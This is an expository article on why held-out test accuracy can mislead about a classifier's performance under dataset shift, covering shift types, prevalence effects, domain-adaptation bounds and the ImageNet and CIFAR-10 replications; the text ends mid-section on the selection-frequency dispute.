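# Held-out test accuracy and performance in deployment under dataset shift

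## What a held-out test measures and how conditions of use can differ

A machine-learning classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to a tissue slide, or "spam" to an email. Its developers collect examples that already have the right label, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until most of its answers on those examples are right. They usually report its accuracy on a held-out test set, meaning labelled examples that they kept out of training. Buyers, regulators and other researchers tend to read that figure as a forecast of how the system will perform in use. How good a forecast it is depends on how closely the conditions of use resemble those of the test.

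### The held-out estimate

Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, searches a large family of models for the one with the lowest average error on the training examples. That average poorly predicts error on new cases because a flexible enough model can memorise its examples. Developers therefore split their data at random, fit the model on the larger part and count its mistakes on the rest.

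Two quantities are in play here. Write $D$ for the distribution of the data, the frequencies with which different inputs and labels occur in some setting. The population error $L_D$ of a model $f$ is the chance that it mislabels a fresh case from $D$. The test error $L_S$ is the fraction it mislabels of the $n$ cases in the test set $S$:

$$L_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x)\neq y] \qquad\qquad L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]$$

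Computing $L_D$ would require every case the setting could ever produce, so we use $L_S$ to estimate it. The estimate is sound if the test cases are drawn independently from $D$ and nobody used them to build or choose the model. The model then gets each test case wrong with probability $L_D$, and $L_S$ varies around $L_D$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{L_D(1-L_D)/n}$. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that the 95% confidence interval for 10,000 images is at most plus or minus one percentage point. With 100 images, it can reach plus or minus ten points.

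This interval covers only sampling error. A million images from the same source would shrink it to a tenth of a point, but the score would still measure accuracy only on that source. Recht and colleagues built a second test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, a drop more than ten times what sampling error allows.

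### Covariate, label and concept shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution on which developers trained and tested a model and the one it meets in use. Data from the developers' own setting are in-distribution, and data from a different one are out-of-distribution. The common taxonomy rests on the two ways of factoring the joint probability of an input $x$ and a label $y$:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

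In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ does not. For example, a phone app that names garden plants might be trained on summer photographs and then receive pictures of bare winter stems. The mix of photographs changes, but the correct plant name for any given photograph stays the same.

In label shift, which medical writers often call prevalence shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, influenza is rarer in July than in January, but it causes the same fevers.

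Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, so the same input now has a different correct label. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in loan policy or in the economy. After such a change, an applicant with a certain income and certain debts who would have repaid last year will default this year. Of the three kinds of shift, a learning system can do least about this one. The old data contain no sign of the change, and the inputs may look the same as before, so a check on incoming data can miss it.

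Which kind of shift is plausible depends partly on the direction of causation. A disease causes its symptoms, so if it becomes rarer, it is reasonable to expect the remaining patients to have the same mix of symptoms as before, which is label shift. In credit scoring, a borrower's behaviour causes the label "good" or "bad", so covariate shift is the more natural starting assumption. It is still an assumption, because under the conditions set out in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Suppose a clinic sees more coughing patients than last year and has not yet tested any of them. If influenza has become more common, a cough is now stronger evidence of influenza, and the model's probabilities are too low. If a wider range of people has started coming in and a cough is as strong evidence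 of influenza as before, the old probabilities still hold. Choosing between these explanations requires knowledge about the clinic.

### New domains and new proportions

Shifts also differ in whether the developers had any data from the places where the system is used. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, treats all the data as a mixture of domains, where a domain is one identifiable source such as a hospital, a camera or a user. The proportions of these domains differ between training and use.

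In domain generalisation, the training and deployment domains do not overlap. For example, developers train a tumour detector on slides from some hospitals, and a different hospital then uses it. In subpopulation shift, every deployment domain also appeared in training, but the proportions have changed. For example, developers may train a filter for abusive comments on data where few comments mention a particular religion, then deploy it on a forum where most do.

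The distinction matters because a held-out test already provides much of the information needed to predict accuracy when the mix of known subgroups changes. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on group A and 60% on group B, and 90% of the test set comes from A. Its overall test accuracy is 91.5%. If A and B are equally common in use, accuracy will be 77.5%, which can be calculated beforehand from the two group accuracies, provided that cases within each group stay the same. This calculation is not possible for a hospital that contributed no data, because the test does not measure accuracy there. Evaluators therefore commonly report accuracy on the worst subgroup when the proportions are in doubt, and average accuracy when the domains are new. Many cases involve both kinds of shift. A model that classifies satellite images must cope with later years, which it cannot have seen, and with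 a different mix of regions, all of which it has seen.

### A worked example: the same accuracy, a different meaning

Label shift can leave accuracy unchanged and still change how often a positive result is correct. For example, a test for some condition might have 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people who have the condition) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who do not). Among 10,000 people in a clinic where half have the condition, it would correctly flag about 4,500 people and wrongly flag about 500. Among 10,000 people in a screening programme where 2% have it, the test would correctly flag about 180 and wrongly flag about 980. Its accuracy would be about 90% in both settings, but the share of flagged people who have the condition would be about 90% in the clinic and 16% in the screening programme.

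| | Clinic, 50% have it | Screening, 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,500 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 500 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | 15.5% |

Accuracy equals prevalence times sensitivity plus the share of healthy people times specificity, so when sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, accuracy is 90% at any prevalence. Precision, which doctors call the positive predictive value, is the share of positive results that are correct. It falls to about 16% in the screening programme because there are 49 healthy people for every sick one. A program that labelled everyone healthy would be 98% accurate there.

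A positive result multiplies the odds of having the condition by sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the clinic, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so the odds after a positive result are 9 to 1. In screening, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so they become 9 to 49, a probability of 15.5%. Under pure label shift, the only new information needed to correct a model's probabilities is the new prevalence.

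The same arithmetic applies to real images. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest for detectors of early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The contest scored eleven teams on 26,408 images, of which 3,232 showed cancerous or precancerous tissue. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920, meaning it ranked a random positive image above a random negative one 92% of the time. When it was set to detect 90% of the lesions, 32% of its alarms were correct. The organisers then resampled the images to one lesion per hundred normal images, their estimate of the ratio in routine surveillance, and the share of correct alarms fell to 3.5%, or about 27 false alarms for each correct one.

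Some measures are therefore less affected by prevalence than others. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and scored them on balanced test sets. They then removed cases from some classes until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without any adjustment to the models, accuracy changed by as much as 0.18 and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by as much as 0.46. AUROC held steady because it does not depend on prevalence, so it can stay the same even when a model produces 27 false alarms per cancer.

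A validation set rich in positives also barely tests the false-alarm rate. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran one detector of market-moving announcements over three sets of candidate dates and checked each detection against official calendars. On the US central bank's meeting dates, where every candidate was real, no detections were false. In the second set, where 82% of candidates were real, 9% of detections were false, and in the third, where about 10% were real, 81.7% were false. Averaging the precision from the first two sets would have given a forecast of 95.5% for the third, where the measured precision was 18.3% and the formula gave 17.7%.

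The calculation succeeded, but it used each set's own detection rate, which was 90% on the central bank's dates and only about two-thirds on the others. A test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the population tested. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) found that one or the other changed significantly with prevalence in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. This usually happens because the kind of patient changes along with the prevalence. A hospital sees advanced disease, which is easy to spot, while a family doctor sees borderline cases. Treating sensitivity and specificity as effectively stable, as the teaching article *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises, is therefore fine for learning the arithmetic but risky in practice.

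Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study that compares hospital patients with controls from the orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in a study of the general population. For a doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result is correct 78% of the time using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's. Adjusting the first study's results for prevalence alone would still give 78%, because the test's sensitivity and specificity also differ between the two populations.

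### Two meanings of "gap"

Researchers who measure the effect of a shift usually report a gap, but they use the word for two different quantities. The fall is the model's score on its own held-out test minus its score in the new setting. The shortfall is the score of a model trained on data from the new setting minus the original model's score, with both models tested on the same cases from that setting.

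Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a detector that counts wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and then used on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder for any detector to tell apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector scores 80% in Europe and 60% in North America, and that a detector trained on North American fields scores 65% there. The fall between regions is 20 points, and the shortfall relative to the locally trained detector is 5. The other 15 points of the fall come from harder pictures, and training on local fields would not recover them.

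A farmer deciding whether to rely on the European detector needs the 60%, and the fall from the advertised 80% shows how badly that figure would have misled her. A developer deciding whether to pay for local labels needs the shortfall. Measuring the shortfall takes many more labelled examples than measuring the fall, because a fair comparison needs as many from the new setting as the original model had from the old. None of the ten WILDS datasets allowed that. For four of them, Koh and colleagues compromised by swapping some local examples into the training set and testing on the rest. That may understate the shortfall a little, because the comparison model has to fit both settings.

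The fall can also be taken apart without training a rival. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from a model that predicts whether a person has a job, which is right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Let $P$ be the old setting, $Q$ the new one and $S$ a population of the kinds of people common in both. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average error on people with characteristics $x$ in each state. Then

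$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first term is large if Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard to predict in West Virginia, and giving such people more weight in training may help. The middle term is large if people with the same characteristics are employed at different rates in the two states. This is concept shift, and addressing it requires new labels or new variables. The last term covers people who are rare or absent in West Virginia, and the remedy is to survey those groups. To find the shared population, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which state a record comes from and give the most weight to records whose state it cannot determine.

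None of the three terms measures the shortfall. Employment in Maryland may be harder to predict from those variables. If so, the middle term will be large, but a model trained there will do little better.

### Kinds of evidence

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups methods for evaluating a model outside its training distribution by whether the evaluator has labelled cases, unlabelled cases or no cases from the new setting. Research on test scores and field performance includes all three kinds, and its methods are used to answer different questions.

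- Mathematical theory can state the conditions under which error in a new setting stays within some bound. It cannot show that a particular hospital meets them.
- Rebuilding a test set by its original recipe shows how far a score depends on details of collection that nobody meant to change.
- Benchmarks of natural shifts measure the size of the drop in many applications. They say little about how often drops happen, because their makers may, as those of WILDS did, pick datasets where the drop is large.
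- Scoring many models on the same two test sets shows whether the better model in the old setting is still the better one in the new.
- Controlled experiments look for causes. Researchers alter one cue in the input, or retrain the same model with nothing changed but the random starting point, and see what happens to models whose test scores are equal.
- External validation, which tests a finished model on data from a source that played no part in its development, measures the fall at a particular site, though usually on past records and without a locally trained rival.
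- Records of systems in daily use include what the people around the system did with its output. Outcomes may arrive late or never, and it is often hard to say how much of them to credit to the model.
- Estimates from unlabelled data can warn of trouble before outcomes are known, on assumptions about the kind of shift that the same data cannot confirm.

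## What theory can and cannot guarantee outside the test distribution

Any guarantee about a new setting depends on an assumption about how that setting relates to the old one. Theorists usually study the case where developers have labelled examples from the old setting, called the source, but only unlabelled inputs from the new one, called the target. For example, a hospital may want to use a model it has bought, but have thousands of scans and no confirmed diagnoses to check the model against.

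### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every model $h$ in a class $H$, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of word counts, they proved that

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the model's error in the target setting and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error in the source setting, which a held-out test estimates.

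The middle term, $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$, measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. Any two models in $H$ disagree at some rate in each setting, and the term is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of models, so it lies between 0 and 1. Estimating it requires no labels, because it depends only on whether the models' answers match.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model can achieve. It is large when the two settings need conflicting rules. For example, "unpredictable" is praise in a review of a thriller but a complaint in a review of a car's steering.

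The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the best joint model.

1. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. Their rate of disagreement in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$.
3. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time.

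Suppose a model has a source error of 5%, the rate at which any two models disagree changes by at most 15 points between source and target, and the best joint model errs on 2% of cases in each. The bound adds the source error, the change in disagreement and the joint model's two errors, so the target error is at most 5 + 15 + 2 + 2 = 24%. A test accuracy of 95% therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least 76% on the target.

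### Why the bound rarely certifies anything

The bound is loose even without shift. If the best model in $H$ errs on 10% of cases and the test and deployment distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and $\lambda$ is 20%, so the bound on that model's deployment error is 30%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found a training objective that lowers the bound to about 20%. The $\lambda$ term remains, and in the worst case no method can avoid it.

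Sampling makes the bound much looser. Developers must estimate the distance from $m'$ unlabelled inputs per setting, which adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers with $d = 1{,}601$ and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it below 1 would take about 730,000 reviews of each type, and bringing it down to five points would take about 420 million. They said themselves that their data were far too few for meaningful numbers.

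The distance can also reach its maximum for reasons unrelated to the task. If one hospital's scanner prints a mark in the corner of each image, a flexible model class can separate the two hospitals perfectly. The middle term is then 1 and the bound is useless, even if the tumours look identical. Computing the distance exactly is infeasible for most model classes, so Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of review apart and measuring its success. This gives a lower estimate of the distance, but a guarantee needs an upper one. The approximation was still informative, because product types that were easier to tell apart also showed larger losses when a model trained on one was used on the other.

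Nobody can measure $\lambda$ without labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues assumed it was negligible for product reviews, since words of praise mostly keep their meaning across products. They noted that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ would not need to adapt a source model.

In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. They computed four bounds on handwritten digits and chest X-rays under favourable conditions, in which labels kept their meaning and every kind of target image also occurred in the source. All four bounds exceeded 1, the highest possible error rate. They tightened some of them by using part of the labelled data to choose a starting network and the rest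 to compute the bound, which then depends on how much the network changes from that start during further training. The resulting guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn at random around the trained one, so it does not certify the single network that a hospital would install.

### Two rules that the data cannot tell apart

A better method cannot make up for missing labels from the population where the model will be used. Suppose all the labelled patients are under 60 and the model will be used on patients over 60. In the labelled group, a raised blood marker always means disease. Two rules fit these data. Under the first, a raised marker means disease at every age. Under the second, the meaning reverses at 60, so a normal marker means disease in older patients.

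The labelled cases fit both rules equally well. The unlabelled records of older patients list ages and marker levels without diagnoses, so they look the same under both rules too. Any procedure therefore receives the same data and produces the same classifier whichever rule is true. Because the rules disagree about every older patient, the classifier's error rates on these patients under the two rules sum to 100%. If it is wrong on 20% of them under the first rule, it is wrong on 80% under the second. Under at least one of the rules, then, it is wrong on at least half of the older patients, which is no better than tossing a coin.

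Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this argument. For any learning method and any sample size, there is a labelling rule that gives the method at least a 50% chance of erring on half or more of the target cases. This is true even under covariate shift, which holds in the age example because each rule assigns a fixed label to any given age and marker level. Under either rule, a single model fits both age groups perfectly, so $\lambda$ is 0. The guarantee fails because the two groups do not overlap and the distance is at its maximum.

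A guarantee needs a small $\lambda$ as well as a small distance. For example, the source cases could be the odd-numbered houses on a long street, all labelled 0, and the target cases the even-numbered ones. Models that split the street at a single point can hardly separate the two groups, yet the even-numbered houses could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1.

The worst case depends on which rules remain possible. If the two rules disagreed about only 10% of older patients, the argument would show only that the worst-case error is at least 5%. A doctor who knows that the marker works the same way at every age can discard the second rule, but that knowledge comes from medicine, not from the data.

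Researchers have recently extended the argument to prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that should contain the right one with a stated probability. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if both the inputs and their labels may change, no method without target labels can reach that probability for every class and still give useful lists. To be valid under one possible labelling, the method must add a label to its lists across a whole region of inputs, and those additions are unnecessary under another possible labelling.

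Another option, described by Stavropoulos, is a learner that must accept the task when the source and target inputs have the same distribution and may reject it otherwise. In the age example, such a learner would have to reject. When it accepts, its guarantee still includes $\lambda$. It can also take a very long time to run. For linear classifiers with $d$ inputs, the known method takes time of roughly $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$ to come within $\epsilon$ of its target, so the exponent is about 100 when $\epsilon = 0.1$.

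### Reweighting the test set

Guarantees become practical when the source and target overlap and labels keep their meaning. Each test case can then count in proportion to how common it is in the field:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

Suppose a model is right on 95% of group A and 70% of group B, and the test set has 900 cases from A and 100 from B. Its test accuracy is 92.5%. If the groups are equally common in deployment, each case from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each case from B a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

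| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct | 855 | 70 | 925 |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 | |
| Weighted cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted correct | 475 | 350 | 825 |

The reweighted accuracy is 82.5%, the same as the average of the two group accuracies. When there are no named groups, developers can still compute weights by training a classifier to tell test inputs from field inputs and converting its probabilities into weights.

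Reweighting the test set to match the deployment population can fail in several ways, one of which is that the test set lacks a group that appears in deployment. If it has no patients over 60, for example, no weighting of the other patients can be used to estimate the model's accuracy for that group.

The second is a large weight. In the example, the 95% confidence interval widens from ±1.6 points to ±4.5 because half of the estimate now comes from 100 cases. If the test set had only 10 cases from B, each would have a weight of 50, and the interval would be about ±14 points. The bound that Breitholtz and Johansson computed by reweighting has the same weakness, because its sampling term is multiplied by the largest weight, which was about 11 in both of their tasks.

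The third is a change in the labels. Developers often reweight the training data in the hope of a better model, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show how much damage this can do. Suppose each patient has a score from 0 to 100, and everyone in the source is ill except those scoring between 85 and 95. The model can only choose a cut-off and call everyone below it ill. Standard training puts the cut-off at 85, which is wrong only about patients above 95. The target contains only patients above 95, so reweighting moves the cut-off to 100. The developers see the same data whether those patients are ill or healthy in the target. If they are ill, reweighting cuts the error there from 100% to 0, but if they are healthy, it raises the error from 0 to 100%.

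### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the weight depends only on the label: it is the class's frequency in the field divided by its frequency in the test set. The field frequency can be estimated without labels from how often the model raises an alarm. If $q$ is the share of field cases that it flags and $\pi$ is the unknown prevalence, then

$$q=\pi\cdot\text{sens}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{spec})\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{q-(1-\text{spec})}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}$$

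In the earlier screening example, the test had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and flagged 11.6% of people, so the estimated prevalence is (0.116 − 0.10)/0.80 = 2%. Developers can then correct each predicted probability by multiplying its odds by the new prevalence odds divided by the old. For example, a model trained on data in which half the patients were ill might give someone a 99% chance of illness. At a prevalence of 2%, the odds fall from 99:1 to 99:49, a probability of 67%. With more than two classes, estimating prevalence uses the full table of how often the model gives each label to each true class.

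The estimate is sensitive to changes in specificity. If specificity in the screening programme were really 88%, the test would flag 13.6% of people and the formula would give a prevalence of 4.5%, more than twice the true figure. Leeflang and colleagues compared tests across populations and found that such changes are common. The formula also assumes that no new class has appeared. If a new disease triggers a positive result, the formula counts its patients as cases of the old one. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) notes that earlier bounds for generalised label shift make the same assumption, and gives a bound for settings whose classes only partly match.

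### Assuming less, or assuming something else

In distributionally robust training, developers who do not know the field distribution specify a set of possible ones and train for the worst of them. In the example with groups A and B, the worst error over all mixes between 90/10 and 50/50 is 17.5%, and over every possible mix it is 30%. The guarantee holds only if the real field distribution is in the set. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out that the usual choice, a small region around the training distribution, suits minor changes but can miss a large change in the mix of groups. Their method, which mixes labelling rules learned from several sources, improved accuracy on image benchmarks but does not guarantee performance in a new setting.

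Another approach compares several data sources to find features that relate to the label in the same way everywhere, assuming some exist. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when this can work. If two hospitals both use portable scanners for their sickest patients, comparing them cannot reveal that scanner type is a shortcut. In the paper's model, when the sources do not differ in such cues, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. When the sources do differ, the number of cases needed in one version of the model grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number needed. The paper also constructs problems where an exhaustive search would find the stable features but no fast algorithm could, provided that a related search problem is as hard as assumed.

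Other recent bounds cover more kinds of shift. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives a bound that includes changes in the labels and can be estimated from samples. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for noisy labels, whereas much earlier theory assumed one correct label per input. Neither overcomes the impossibility argument, because measuring a change in the labels requires labelled cases from deployment.

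### Shifts that nobody designed to be hard

A worst-case bound covers every labelling rule that its assumptions allow, including ones that would never occur. The 2010 bound is also the same for any two models in the class with equal source error, because its other terms do not depend on the model. It therefore cannot show which of the two will do better in deployment, or whether models with higher test scores tend to still do better after a shift. Answering these questions requires measurements on real shifts.

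Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the fact that nobody chooses the true labelling rule to defeat a particular model. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. If the critic disagrees on 3% of source cases and 20% of target cases, the difference is 17 points. Adding the first model's source error of 5% bounds its target error at 22%, plus a small allowance for sampling. The bound is valid if the true labels would not produce a larger difference than the critic. In the age example, a critic that could reverse the rule at 60 would raise the bound to 100%.

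Rosenfeld and Garg report that the bound held almost without exception on a range of image datasets and remained informative when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. However, in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved that the training objective used for the critic can miss the largest disagreement even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. Their replacement objective found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tried. Even with a perfect critic, the bound would still depend on the assumption about the true labels, and the evidence for that assumption is that it held on the shifts tested so far.

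## Repeating the construction of a test set: ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Building a new test set by the original procedure produces about the mildest shift that researchers can arrange. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Every model they tested scored lower on the new images, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

### How they rebuilt the test sets

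CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords, and paid students to pick suitable ones. Recht and colleagues found the keyword behind each CIFAR-10 image and drew new images from the most common keywords in the same proportions. The proportions matter because a class can contain an unexpected mix of images. The most common keyword in the "airplane" class, for example, is "stealth bomber". One of them picked candidates, as the students had, and another threw out unclear ones, as the original researchers had. After removing near-copies of existing images, they had a new test set of 2,000 images.

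ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, which came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for photographs uploaded just after the original collection ended. They took the results in order of upload, because Flickr's relevance ranking might use models trained on ImageNet. This gave them 208,145 candidates, many blurred or irrelevant.

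To filter the candidates, Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, as ImageNet's makers had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who ticked an image is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained some original validation images, so the same workers rated both sets. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that band.

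The new set of 10,000 images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images. The researchers also checked every image by hand. At one stage, about half of the new great white shark images showed statues or museum models, so they replaced some of these with images of live sharks. They ran no models on either new test set until it was finished.

### Three sources of a drop

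Write $S$ and $D$ for the original test set and its distribution, and $S'$ and $D'$ for the new ones. The rise in a model's error splits into three parts:

$$L_{S'}-L_S=\underbrace{(L_D-L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_D)}_{\text{distribution}}+\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{D'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old score overstates the model's accuracy because developers used the test set to choose the model. A developer who tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the best test score has slightly fitted the model to those test images. The distribution gap arises if the new images are harder on average. The sampling gap comes from random variation in which images were drawn, and is about one percentage point in either direction for sets of this size.

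A drop in one model's accuracy from the original test set to the new one could come from overfitting to the original images through repeated testing or from a difference in distribution between the two sets. Comparing many models developed over time can help separate these causes. Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost ten years, and the later, higher-scoring models followed the most tuning. If their gains came from fitting particular test images, accuracy on new images would level off while accuracy on the original images kept rising.

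### The scores

| | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Random features (an older method) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
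| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

A straight line summarises each set of scores well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new}=1.69\times\text{old}-72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{new}=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2$$

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original CIFAR-10 test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. None of the 34 CIFAR-10 models moved more than four places in the ranking, and the new set's 2,000 images were often too few to distinguish models with adjacent ranks. The best ImageNet model on the original set ranked third on the new one, within 0.1 percentage points of the top model.

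The models developed with the most tuning lost the fewest percentage points on CIFAR-10, and accuracy gains did not level off on either benchmark. Overfitting to the test set would produce the opposite pattern.

The best model's error rate on CIFAR-10 almost tripled, from 1.6% on the original test set to 4.5% on the new one. The random-features model's error rate a little less than doubled, from 16.7% to 32.1%. The best model's test score was therefore the less accurate of the two as a proportional estimate of how many mistakes to expect, even though its error rate rose by fewer percentage points.

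Recht and colleagues also note that their results do not rule out every kind of overfitting. If tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the ranking and the slope would be the same. A direct test would need unused images from the original collection, and they knew of none.

Recht et al. used cross-validation as the closest substitute for a new sample from CIFAR-10's original source. They pooled the training and test images, split them again five times, and retrained three networks on each split. Accuracy on the held-out images stayed within a point of accuracy on the official test set, while accuracy on the new test set was four to nine points lower. The held-out test was therefore a good estimate of accuracy on images from its own source. The check is imperfect because developers also tune their methods on the training images.

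### What made the new images harder

Recht and colleagues tested several explanations for the CIFAR-10 drop. About 8% of the original test images were near-copies of training images, which models almost always classify correctly, but these accounted for only 0.6 points of a typical network's drop. Retuning a network's settings raised its accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training data raised a retrained network's accuracy from 84.9% to at most 85.4%. Training on some images from the new source thus seems to help little, although 1,000 images are few beside the 50,000 already in the training set.

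Recht and colleagues also trained networks to tell whether an image came from the original CIFAR-10 test set or the new one, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. By this measure of distance, which Ben-David and colleagues also used, the two sets are almost identical, yet common networks were about 8 points less accurate on the new one. The networks trained to tell the sets apart had only 3,200 images to learn from, so they may have missed a real difference.

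The new images were not noticeably harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the 5% of each set that models misclassified most often, and on average they did slightly better on the new images.

On ImageNet, the method of filtering candidate images made a large difference to accuracy. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same Flickr pool, one of images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 and one of the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

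| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, but average accuracy on them differs by up to 14 points. The accuracies of all the tested convolutional networks that outperformed AlexNet span an equally wide range. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how readily people agreed on the labels.

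### The dispute over selection frequency

Workers selected images in the matched set slightly more often than those in the original, so the matched set should not have been harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traced most of the accuracy drop to the matching. Only about ten workers rated each image, so its measured selection frequency was a rough estimate of the true one.

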